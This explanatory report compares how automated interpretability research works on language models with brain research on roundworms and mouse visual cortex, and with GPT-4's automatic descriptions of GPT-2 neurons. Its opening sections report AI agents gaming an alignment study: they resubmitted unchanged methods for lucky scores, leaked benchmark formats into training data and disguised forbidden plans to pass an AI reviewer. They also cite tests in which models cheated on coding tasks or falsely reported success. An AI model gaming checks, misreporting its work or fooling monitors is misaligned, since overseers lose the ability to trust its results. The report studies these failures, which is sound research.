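The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers submitted an idea and could not improve it, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy results. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would still be about 5 points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should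 choose the benchmarks and refine the promising methods that agents find.

An AI monitor then checked the records of 1,601 attempts, and a further review confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported method. But the count includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and the final reviewer was the same model that ran the agents. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

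Both trials train models to behave better but do not explain how the models work. Some of the agents' methods used a model's internals. One that recovered 0.93 of the gap in the weak-to-strong trial began by searching the strong model's activations for a pattern that separates true answers from false ones. But the score counted only correct labels, so it would have been just as high if the pattern had meant something else. The trials are good evidence that agents can raise a score once people have supplied one. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is now moving to designing evaluations. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, likewise argued that the scarce skill is turning a vague concern into a precise question, and did not expect AI to replace human judgement there within 18 months.

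### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that success on scored problems will not carry over easily to the rest of alignment research. Pfau, who is also behind the proposal, is a co-author. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can verify success and agree about it, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

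One of the two fuzzy tasks that worry them most is judging how well a proxy reflects what researchers care about. It isn't safe to find out whether a very capable system would do serious harm by giving it the opportunity, so researchers have to measure something else, such as its answers to an honesty test or a probe's reading of its activations. They then have to decide how much the measurement reveals about the system's behaviour elsewhere. A machine can take the measurement, but the decision remains just as fuzzy.

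The other task is combining evidence that is not independent. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a model is dangerous, and each of ten studies, taken alone, would halve those odds. If the studies are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. If all ten depend on the same assumption and in effect repeat one piece of evidence, the odds fall only to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 per cent. Copies of one AI model share weights, training data and probably blind spots, so their studies are more likely to overlap than studies by separate human teams. They can also produce far more studies than anyone can check for overlap.

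Training on human approval creates a further problem, because the errors that survive it are the ones people tend not to notice. For example, a body of work might contain 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch nine times in ten, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch one time in ten. Reviewers would then find 50 errors and miss 50. If training removes 45 of the obvious errors and 5 of the subtle ones, reviewers will find 9 of the remaining errors and miss 41. The number they find has fallen by 82 per cent but the number they miss by only 18 per cent, so the work has improved much less than it seems to them.

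These figures are invented, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure the effect in real research. They cite developers' own tests from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29 per cent. They acknowledge that many such errors are fairly easy to catch now, but expect this to become harder as AI systems take on work that is harder to verify.

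In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on this, because a company might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. The objection is weaker for everyday interpretability, because a mistaken account of how a model recalls the location of the Colosseum does little damage, and another group can rerun the experiment. It is stronger when researchers conclude that a model has no hidden aims, since a mistake there could influence a decision to release the model.

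There may be ways to strengthen human judgement on fuzzy tasks. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data, then testing whether physicists from other fields can recover them with the system's help. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests on completed research. Both ideas require some questions with known answers, and both assume that a procedure that works on those questions will also work on the rest. Breaking a hard judgement into easier ones may help too, but someone still has to combine the correlated answers.

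### Which interpretability questions have a cheap check

Interpretability has plenty of crisp questions, but some of the questions that people most want answered are not among them.

| Question | Cheap check |
|---|---|
| Does this part of the network affect the answer? | Change the part and rerun the model |
| Does this description fit this unit? | Use the description to predict the unit's activations, and compare them with the recorded ones |
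| Do the findings help to predict behaviour in new cases? | Compare the predictions with what the model does |
| Can this investigator find a hidden behaviour? | Plant one in a model, so that the answer is known |
| Is this the right explanation, or one of several that fit? | None in general |
| Is anything important missing from the explanation? | None in general |
| Does the model have an aim that no test has brought out? | None |
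| Do people understand the explanation? | None without testing people |

A check in the upper half of the table can help answer a question in the lower half, but how much it helps is itself a fuzzy judgement. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* suggests that a method that has learned to predict how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt has probably found parts of the network that also help show whether a failure was deliberate. But it adds that the same method may be no use for detecting a long-term plan that unfolds over texts ten times longer than any the method has seen. Another commenter on the proposal thought that machines might be able to check whether an explanation matches the model's computation, but that a rising score would not show that people understood the model better.

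Neuroscientists can ask the same kinds of question about a brain, but each check takes time with a live animal, which makes it far too slow to use as a reward over thousands of attempts. Easier checking therefore gives artificial networks a strong advantage on the questions in the upper half of the table. On those in the lower half, network researchers still have better access and faster experiments, but like neuroscientists they have to rely on human judgement to decide whether an answer is right.

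## The roundworm: a nervous system mapped and stimulated neuron by neuron

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long, comes closest of any animal to offering the access researchers have to an artificial network. It has 302 neurons, and biologists can recognise each one from worm to worm. They have a diagram of its wiring, can watch most of the neurons in its head at once, and can excite a chosen neuron with light. The worm is therefore a good test of how much each kind of access helps researchers and how much effort it takes.

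### The wiring diagram

In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the first map of an animal's whole nervous system. They photographed very thin slices of worm with an electron microscope and followed each neuron from one photograph to the next. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the group first tried to use a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, then resorted to marking printed photographs with coloured pens. The project took 15 years. The map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and 2,000 contacts with muscles. It combined data from five animals, including a larva and a male.

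Mapping has since become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original map cost about $16,500 per neuron, or roughly $5 million for the whole worm. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, partly because AI now does much of the tracing and people mainly correct its errors. But automation has gone furthest in mapping, which is done on dead tissue, and nobody can record the activity of a nervous system nearly as completely as they can map it.

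A wiring diagram leaves out a connection's speed, as well as the strength and sign (whether it excites or inhibits) that Olah mentioned. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, give the example of a neuron called AFD. Judging by its genes, AFD should inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases neuropeptides. These small signalling molecules can drift through the fluid between cells and act on neurons the sender never touches. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them, and the diagram shows none of their routes.

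These gaps have hindered attempts to simulate the worm. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*, a 2025 essay by a researcher in the field, describes more than 25 years of attempts with little success. A team at Hiroshima University had the diagram in 2004 but not the electrical properties of the connections, so it used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm react to a poke as a real worm would. The simulation could do little else. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working on a similar project at MIT, expected to be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Dalrymple abandoned the project a year later, and the problem was still open in 2025.

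### Exciting one neuron and watching the rest

Randi and colleagues measured the signals directly. They engineered worms in which every neuron carried the proteins needed for optogenetics and calcium imaging, and coloured labels that help identify the cell. Such a worm is hard to make. *TWISP*, a paper on the strain, explains that the usual combinations of these proteins are poorly suited to measuring signals across a whole nervous system. For example, the light needed to film the neurons can also excite them. The light-sensitive protein can also harm a developing worm, so the researchers used a drug to switch on the protein's gene later in development.

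Each worm lay awake but immobilised under a microscope. A laser excited one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while a camera recorded the calcium signals of the other neurons in the head. Thirty seconds later, the laser moved to another neuron, chosen mostly at random. A session lasted up to 40 minutes, long enough for 80 stimulations, so the 113 worms gave at most about 9,000 stimulations and 75 hours of recording.

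The recordings cover 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs there. The pairs are ordered, so the effect of neuron A on neuron B counts separately from the effect of B on A. The researchers observed some pairs once and others as many as 59 times. They called a pair functionally connected if exciting the first neuron produced a consistent response in the second, and 1,310 pairs (6 per cent) passed this test. A second test identified pairs in which the second neuron reliably did not respond. Many pairs passed neither test, so the atlas leaves them undecided.

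Stimulations had to be repeated because the same one often gave different results. A response could change in size, timing or even direction between trials or between worms, whereas one run would have been enough in an artificial network.

The experiment was only partly automated. Software controlled the imaging, but people mounted the worms one at a time, and after each session they identified the neurons by comparing their colour, position and size with a reference atlas. Some neurons were too dim or too crowded to identify reliably.

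### How far the signals departed from the wiring

To see what the wiring diagram would have predicted, Randi and colleagues built a simulation from it. They took the strength of each connection from the diagram, estimated its sign from gene expression, and used common assumptions about how neurons behave over time. The simulation was partly right, in that pairs of neurons for which it predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly.

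Across all pairs, however, the fit was very poor. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction that gives every pair the same average response. The simulation's R² was below 0, so it was less accurate than predicting that average, which requires no information about the wiring.

The simulation's assumptions could be partly responsible. But many pairs of neurons joined directly by a synapse reliably showed no response, and this mismatch with the wiring diagram does not depend on any simulation. Randi and colleagues also fitted the simulation's connection strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections. The fit improved but remained poor, which suggests that the diagram is missing routes between neurons as well as the strengths and signs of connections.

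They then tested 18 mutant worms with a defect in the release of neuropeptides and some other chemical signals. The mutants' responses matched the wiring better than the other worms' responses did, though still not well. In 53 pairs of neurons, the second neuron responded in engineered worms without the defect but reliably failed to respond in the mutants. These pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses.

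The neuron RID, for example, has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, but many neurons responded when the laser excited it. For three types of neuron that responded strongly, the shortest wired routes from RID depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four wiring diagrams. These neurons' responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants.

The atlas also predicted which neurons would be active together in an undisturbed worm more accurately than was possible from the wiring, although its best result depended on choosing which six neurons to drive in the simulation. The engineered worms crawl at about 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and Randi and colleagues acknowledge that the worms' signals may differ too. Because the laser excited one neuron at a time, the atlas cannot show how neurons act in combination.

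The failure of the worm's wiring diagram is a reason to doubt that neuroscientists could catch up just by mapping more brains. It does not undermine the claim that code and weights completely describe an artificial network, because such a network has no counterpart to the neuropeptides that bypass the worm's wiring.

### The price of 90,902 pairs

The whole worm has 302 × 301 = 90,902 ordered pairs of neurons. If every pair needed its own stimulation, at the atlas's pace of one every 30 seconds, the work would take about 32 days of continuous recording and, at 80 stimulations per worm, about 1,140 worms. If a small language model takes a hundredth of a second to process a short sentence with one unit altered, the same number of interventions would take about 15 minutes.

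This calculation overstates the work needed for both the worm and the artificial network, because one intervention can test many pairs. If a microscope could record every neuron at once, stimulating each of the 302 neurons once would cover all the pairs. A researcher who alters one unit in an artificial network can likewise record every other unit in the same run.

| Task | Worm | Small language model |
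|---|---|---|
| One intervention for each of 90,902 pairs | 32 days, about 1,140 worms | 15 minutes |
| One intervention for each of 302 units, recording all the others | 2.5 hours, 4 worms | 3 seconds |

The network is 3,000 times as fast in both rows, but the second row shows the worm under ideal conditions. In practice, Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to cover two thirds of the pairs in the head, and most of those pairs showed no clear connection. If their method worked equally well in the rest of the body, the same coverage of all 302 neurons would take about 180 worms and 120 hours. Faster lasers would not remove the gap between 4 worms and 180, because it comes from noise, missed targets, unidentified neurons, and the repetitions needed to make up for them.

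The network loses much of its advantage when researchers want to study all of it. Altering each of GPT-2's roughly 300,000 units once would take 50 minutes for a single sentence. Researchers would need to test many sentences, because a unit that does nothing in one may matter in another, and testing 1,000 would take 35 days on one processor. With 100 processors, they could finish in about eight hours. A laboratory with 100 microscopes would still need a supply of engineered worms, which all differ slightly from one another.

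### What it would take to measure the whole worm

Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose to go well beyond pairs. They want to learn how each neuron's output depends on all its inputs, then assemble the results into a simulation that responds to any stimulus or manipulation as a real worm would. They estimate the recording time as

*T* = *c*² × *K* × *t*.

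Here *t* is the time needed to characterise a neuron with a single input, which they estimate at 10 seconds. *K* is the number of parameters that describe how a real neuron combines its inputs, and *c* reflects how hard it is to tell those inputs apart. If two neurons are always active together, a researcher who only watches them cannot tell which one drives a third. Stimulating them separately keeps *c* low by making their effects distinguishable. With *c* = 3 and *K* = 10,000, the formula gives 9 × 10,000 × 10 = 900,000 seconds.

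The 900,000 seconds come to 250 hours, or a little over ten days, though Haspel and colleagues convert them to 250 days. Ten days is only about three times as much recording as the atlas required. A later version of the proposal would divide the recording among 900 worms, at 1,000 seconds each.

The estimate depends heavily on *K*, and Haspel and colleagues write that "No one knows" its value. They think it is probably between 1,000 and 100,000, which would put the total between 25 and 2,500 hours. They also assume that researchers can pool recordings from different worms, although wiring and activity vary somewhat between individuals.

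Most of the proposal is about replacing human labour. Narrow fluid channels would carry paralysed worms to the microscope and line them up ten at a time, and software would identify the neurons. The researchers would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying the light-sensitive protein. A flash over the whole body would then excite about two neurons on average, a different set in each worm, so nobody would have to aim a laser. Haspel and colleagues expect one such setup to handle about 50,000 worms a year, or roughly one every ten minutes around the clock. If this worked, machines could run long series of experiments on worms with little human help, as they already can on yeast.

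Progress since then has been slow. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in late 2025 that no large dataset yet covered 90 per cent of the worm's neurons. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* adds that the data on molecules, wiring and activity come from different worms, so they are hard to combine. Modellers still rely on the 2023 atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, compares simulated stimulations with it, and *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) uses it as a fixed set of test data. That set has no observations for the stimulation of 20 of the 188 head neurons.

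Without better recordings, researchers may judge a simulation by whether it moves like a worm. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), a design document from a long-running project to simulate the animal, sets the goal of matching laboratory measurements of crawling to within 15 per cent. Such a check is easy to automate, but a simulation can pass it without working as the worm's nervous system does. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and colleagues connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly but, as the researchers point out, taught them nothing about either animal. A stricter test would excite neurons in the simulation and compare the responses with those of real worms, which again requires recordings.

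The worm is hard to study because its neurons are complicated as well as hard to access. A single worm neuron may take thousands of parameters to describe, can process separate signals in different parts of the cell, and responds differently as the animal's state changes, while an artificial unit always applies the same simple function to its inputs. Even with perfect instruments, 302 neurons could therefore take more work to describe than 302 units. Comparing the times does not show how much of the difference comes from poor access and how much from more complicated neurons.

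Haspel and colleagues regard accurate prediction as only a first step. They would then experiment on the simulation to explain the worm's behaviour in terms such as memory and decision-making. Even with complete access to the simulated worm, they would still have to work out what its 302 neurons were doing.

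## The mouse visual cortex: how much of a brain experiment machines can run

A mouse's visual cortex has far too many neurons for anyone to excite them one at a time, as biologists did in the worm's head. But software can now choose which images to show the animal. Neuroscientists want to find the image that excites a given neuron most, but they can't try every possible image, so they have traditionally picked a few kinds in advance, such as stripes at different angles. An artificial network trained to predict the neuron's responses can search much more widely.

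### An image designed overnight

Walker and Sinz, with colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine and elsewhere, described such a search in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). An inception loop is a closed-loop experiment, in which a computer chooses the next stimulus from the results so far.

On the first day, a mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and viewed 5,000 photographs once each, plus another 100 ten times each. Each photograph stayed on the screen for half a second, with a short pause before the next, so the series took about 90 minutes. During this time, a microscope recorded calcium signals from more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex.

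Overnight, the researchers trained a network to predict each neuron's response to any image. The network had a core shared by all the neurons and a small separate output stage for each one, and it accounted for the mouse's gaze direction, pupil size and running speed. Its predictions were 78 per cent as accurate as the noise in the recordings allowed. The computer then used the network as a stand-in for the brain and designed the image that would raise one neuron's predicted response the most. It did this with feature visualization, a technique Olah recommends for artificial networks.

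Over the following days, the mouse saw the finished images while the microscope recorded the same neurons. Across five mice, 569 of 750 neurons responded more strongly to the image designed for them than to the best image from a simpler, linear model. This preference was statistically significant for 228 neurons, while 10 responded significantly more strongly to the linear model's image. In one mouse, the researchers also tested the textbook stimulus for this part of the brain, a blurred patch of stripes called a Gabor, and 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to the designed image. Many of the designed images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, which an experimenter who tested only stripes would have missed.

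These success rates probably don't hold for the visual cortex as a whole. Walker and Sinz picked neurons that responded reliably, and among those they favoured the ones the network predicted much better than the linear model did.

In the inception loop, people chose the question and designed the procedure, and software chose the images. This is the middle of the three degrees of automation, although people still had to handle the mouse.

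### Experiments on a digital twin

In neuroscience, a digital twin is a network that predicts how a particular animal's neurons respond. Walker and Sinz had to train theirs from scratch for every mouse. Wang, Fahey and colleagues built one with a shared core that can be reused for new animals (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025). They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice, and trained the core on more than 900 minutes of neural activity from eight of the mice as they watched natural videos. For each new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the parts specific to that animal.

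A twin's score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, scaled so that 1 is the best any model could do given the noise. Twins trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of recording to score above 0.65 for all four new mice. Twins that used the shared core needed less than half an hour.

The twins also worked for kinds of stimulus that were absent from their training, including still photographs, moving dots and drifting stripes. On drifting stripes, twins with the shared core scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, a level that single-mouse twins reached only after more than an hour. Wang and colleagues also measured each neuron's preferred angle in both the mouse and its twin. For the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preferences, the two measurements typically differed by 4 degrees. With scores of 0.55 and 0.65, the twins' predictions of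 individual responses can still be well off, but a researcher could rely on a twin to find the preferred angle of most of the strongly tuned neurons.

With a good twin, researchers can run as many experiments as they like on the network and confirm a few of them in the animal. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used a twin to study how much an image can change and still excite a neuron. For each neuron, they generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible, but whose predicted responses were all at least 85 per cent of that for the neuron's best image. They also ran 41 million pieces of photographs through the twin to see whether natural images could do as well. Showing them all to a mouse at the pace of the original inception loop would have taken 14 months without a break.

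The researchers then showed the designed images to eight mice. The 500 neurons they tested responded on average 75 per cent as strongly as they did to their best image, not far below the prediction. The images also revealed that, for many neurons, the patch of the scene they respond to has two parts. These neurons respond strongly when one part contains a fixed pattern and the other contains any piece of a particular texture. Software produced the images, but the researchers recognised this arrangement and worked out how to test it.

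Language models can take over some of that interpretation. *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe what excites each of 643 neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. For each neuron, a twin picked the 15 photographs out of 1.2 million that should excite it most. The language model read detailed captions of those photographs and wrote a hypothesis about what they had in common. An image generator then made new pictures from the hypothesis, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

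In V4, an area midway through the visual system, the best new picture beat 95 per cent of natural photographs for 96 per cent of the neurons. Software had adjusted the position, size and angle of each picture, but random photographs adjusted in the same way reached that level for only 9 per cent of neurons. The hypotheses therefore contained information about the twin. We can be less sure that they are equally true of the monkeys, because no monkey saw the pictures. Lad and colleagues kept only the neurons that the twin predicted well, about half of those recorded in V4. They also warn that the captioning model, the image generator and the twin were all trained on similar photographs, so the three might share a bias towards features that matter little to the animal.

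This system ran each step once, in an order people had fixed, so it too belongs at the middle degree. Lad and colleagues propose agents that would choose what to test next on the twin and pass only their most confident predictions to experimenters. An agent that also picked its own questions would reach the highest degree. Lad and colleagues leave open whether such agents could make new discoveries, and their own descriptions mostly recovered properties neuroscientists already knew.

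A twin also doesn't reliably predict what happens when someone alters the brain. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) points out that researchers can read every unit in a twin, but that twins are not models of the cortex's circuits. A twin's outputs correspond to recorded neurons, but its internal units need not correspond to any cell, so ablating a unit doesn't predict the effect of silencing a neuron.

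Other models are built for that purpose. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a network whose units lie on a map matched to the monkey's higher visual cortex. The researchers used the model to choose images and stimulation sites, then electrically stimulated living monkeys. The model's predictions correlated with shifts in the monkeys' responses.

### Does the designed image show what drives the real neuron?

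When a computer optimises an image for a unit in an artificial network, everything in the image is there because it raised that unit's activation. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* expresses doubt that the same holds when the network is a stand-in for a brain, because some of the image might excite the stand-in without being necessary for the biological neuron.

Suppose a designed image contains a corner and a stripe, and the twin responds to both but the real neuron responds only to the corner. The neuron will still fire strongly when the mouse sees the image, so the experiment will look like a success, and the researchers will wrongly conclude that the neuron detects corners with stripes. The strong responses that Walker and Sinz recorded can't rule out this error.

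The remedy is to remove part of the image and show it to the animal again, which Ding and colleagues did for the two parts they had identified. Masking the fixed pattern reduced the real neurons' responses to 74 per cent of their previous level, and masking the textured part reduced them to 33 per cent. Both parts therefore contribute to the neurons' responses. The test does not show that every detail within each part contributes, and a finer test would need more images and more time with the mouse.

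Ding and colleagues also designed the images again with a different kind of network and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the images reflect a quirk of one model. This agreement is weaker evidence than masking, since two networks trained on the same recordings can learn the same mistake. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* screened more than a million images per neuron. It relies on agreement between models for much of its support, and acknowledges that its conclusions rest mainly on twins, not direct experiments.

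### A million corrections to a cubic millimetre

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) combined recordings from a mouse with a wiring map of the same tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team recorded about 76,000 neurons in 14 sessions over a week. They then mapped roughly a cubic millimetre of the mouse's brain. This volume contained more than 200,000 cells and 524 million detected synapses.

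Machines did much of the repetitive work. One machine cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices. People still had to watch it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it before it ruined several slices in a row. Five automated electron microscopes then photographed the slices for about six months. Artificial networks traced the cells and detected the synapses. When people checked a sample by hand, they estimated that 96 per cent of the detected synapses were real and that the networks had found 89 per cent of all the synapses present.

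The software had much more trouble with axons, the long thin fibres that carry a neuron's output. By September 2024, the map had received 1,046,656 corrections, more than 164,000 of them from an automated system. Even so, axons had been proofread for only 1,433 of the roughly 84,000 neurons that the software had separated from their neighbours. One axon takes between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. At 500 a week, correcting the rest by hand would take roughly 330 to 3,300 person-years.

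Automated proofreading is therefore essential, and it can prevent serious mistakes. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* reports that the uncorrected map contained more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons that seemed to share four or more synapses. About 97 per cent of these were errors in which the software had merged separate cells. An AI system that relied on the uncorrected map could have reported thousands of strong connections that did not exist.

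Mapping the tissue destroyed it, but a digital twin lets researchers keep testing how the neurons would have responded. Wang and colleagues built one for the MICrONS mouse. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used it and found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, across layers and visual areas. The twin placed the centres of the neurons' receptive fields (the parts of the scene they respond to) closer to the middle of the screen than a classical method did. This could be an error in the twin or an improvement on the classical method, but the main findings were the same either way.

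Despite its machinery, MICrONS reached only the lowest degree of automation, since people collected the data and software analysed it. Later researchers can move up a degree by using the digital twin, because software can run new experiments on it.

### Agents that analyse recordings

AI systems are also taking over the analysis of electrical recordings. People once had to group the spikes by hand, a step called spike sorting. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes newer algorithms that need very little help, some of them fast enough to sort spikes during a recording and so guide a closed-loop experiment. People often still check the output. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025), a fully automated program sorted recordings from mice, and the researchers then checked the results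 by hand and removed the supposed neurons that were only noise.

Agents can now choose the steps of an analysis as well as carry them out. *EasyBCI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that was asked, in one sentence, to detect spikes in a recording. It inferred the type of recording from the sampling rate and the number of channels, planned and ran the processing, and wrote a quality report. It also set a stricter threshold than one common default, on the grounds that the probe passed through brain regions with different levels of noise. The task did not include deciding which neuron each spike came from, which is harder than detecting spikes. *NS-Copilot* (2026) covers more of the analysis. Its agents start from raw data and a description of the task, then plan the work, write the code and summarise the results.

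These systems are at the lowest degree of automation because people have already run the experiment, but they may still save a lot of labour. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) tests coding agents on seven stages of an optogenetics study in flies, from tracking the animals on video to the final statistics. A single stage can take a developer days to months to build.

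The study compares the agents' work with expert annotations and established software, because a mistake at any stage can invalidate the conclusion. If an agent got each stage right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all seven stages right only 48 per cent of the time.

### What still takes people, animals and time

An animal care committee had to approve the procedures before any of the mouse experiments could start. Someone had to breed and care for mice whose neurons produce the glowing protein. Surgeons then anaesthetised each mouse and opened a four-millimetre window in its skull. Wang and colleagues gave their mice at least five days to recover, and they adjusted the eye-tracking camera by hand for each session. A session can last only as long as the mouse stays attentive and the recording stays stable.

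The experimenters also have to find the same neurons again the next day. Walker and Sinz took a three-dimensional image of the tissue at each session, matched the cells by position, and checked that each cell still responded similarly to the repeated photographs. This worked over several days. Over longer periods the neurons change, as *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* notes, but a twin still represents the animal as it was during the recording.

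The visual cortex is one of the easier places to automate brain research. Experimenters can control the input precisely, and the mice in these studies only had to watch a screen, so they didn't need the weeks of training that a decision task can take. Wang and colleagues model only parts of the visual system during passive viewing, and name natural behaviour in freely moving animals as a next step.

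Even there, the need to confirm results in the animal limits the pace. In one test, Ding and colleagues showed each image 20 times because a neuron's response varies between showings. At that rate, and with the timing of the original inception loop, a 90-minute session has room for 300 images, or two for each of 150 neurons. An agent could test millions of images on the twin the night before, but it would have to choose 300 to show the mouse.

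## GPT-2's neurons: automatic descriptions with automatic scores

A mouse can look at only a few hundred images in a session, but researchers can run as much text as they like through a language model. The slow part used to be working out what the text that excited each unit had in common, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 units, usually called neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Leike, a co-author, called this OpenAI experiment a glimpse of automated alignment research.

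### Describe, predict, compare

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method before trying to improve it. Software ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and picked the five that activated a given unit most. GPT-4 read these five, with the unit's activation written beside every token, and wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how strongly the unit would respond to each token in other excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a description no better than guessing.

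Suppose a unit responds to the words "The shop sold cheap winter boots" as shown below, and GPT-4 predicts its activations from two rival descriptions. The numbers are invented, but *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 saw activations on the same scale, from 0 to 10.

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "words about buying and selling" | Predicted from "nouns" |
|---|---|---|---|
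| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shop | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| sold | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| cheap | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| winter | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| boots | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each column averages 3. To find the correlation, we subtract 3 from every number, multiply each real value by the prediction for the same word, and add the products. For "words about buying and selling", the products are 9, 30, 15, 0, 9 and 9, which add up to 72. The squared differences from the average add up to 72 for the real activations and 78 for the predictions, so the score is 72 / √(72 × 78) = 0.96. For "nouns", the products are 9, 18, −9, 0, −9 and −9, which add up to 0, so the score is 0, even though "shop" is a noun and excites the unit most.

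OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on a random sample, with a weaker model making the predictions, the average score was about 0.12. Scores are low partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short description can cover. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did, and scores fell when OpenAI applied the method to larger models.

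The method automated four steps of the research loop (hypothesis, experiment, measurement and check), though people had set the procedure in advance. In a side experiment, the team also automated revision. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples, software ran them through the model, and GPT-4 rewrote the description using the resulting activations. This raised the scores. Lee and colleagues put the cost of having GPT-4 describe 1,000 units with five versions of the prompt at about $200, or 4 cents a description. At that price, describing every unit in GPT-2 XL once would cost about $12,000, not counting scoring.

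### What a high score does not prove

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They tested each neuron on sentences containing words that fit its description, and searched a large body of text for anything else that activated it. On average, the neurons responded to only 64 per cent of the examples that fit their descriptions, and half of the examples that activated them did not fit the descriptions.

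Huang and colleagues show how a bad description can get a high score. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong. OpenAI scored each description on ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the unit and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that any of the five random ones does, so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

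*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that descriptions written from the examples that activated a feature most strongly were concise and specific, but became much less accurate as the activations got weaker. Descriptions written from the whole range of activations lost less accuracy, though some were too broad to be useful. A researcher who scores descriptions only on strong examples won't notice this drop in accuracy.

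A description can fit every activation of a unit without explaining how the unit affects the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a unit that responds to full stops, which might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter or might help the model count sentences. The unit's description and score would be the same in either case.

Bills and colleagues also tested effects by replacing a unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measuring how much the model's output changed. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), this took a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which it considered a reasonable substitute.

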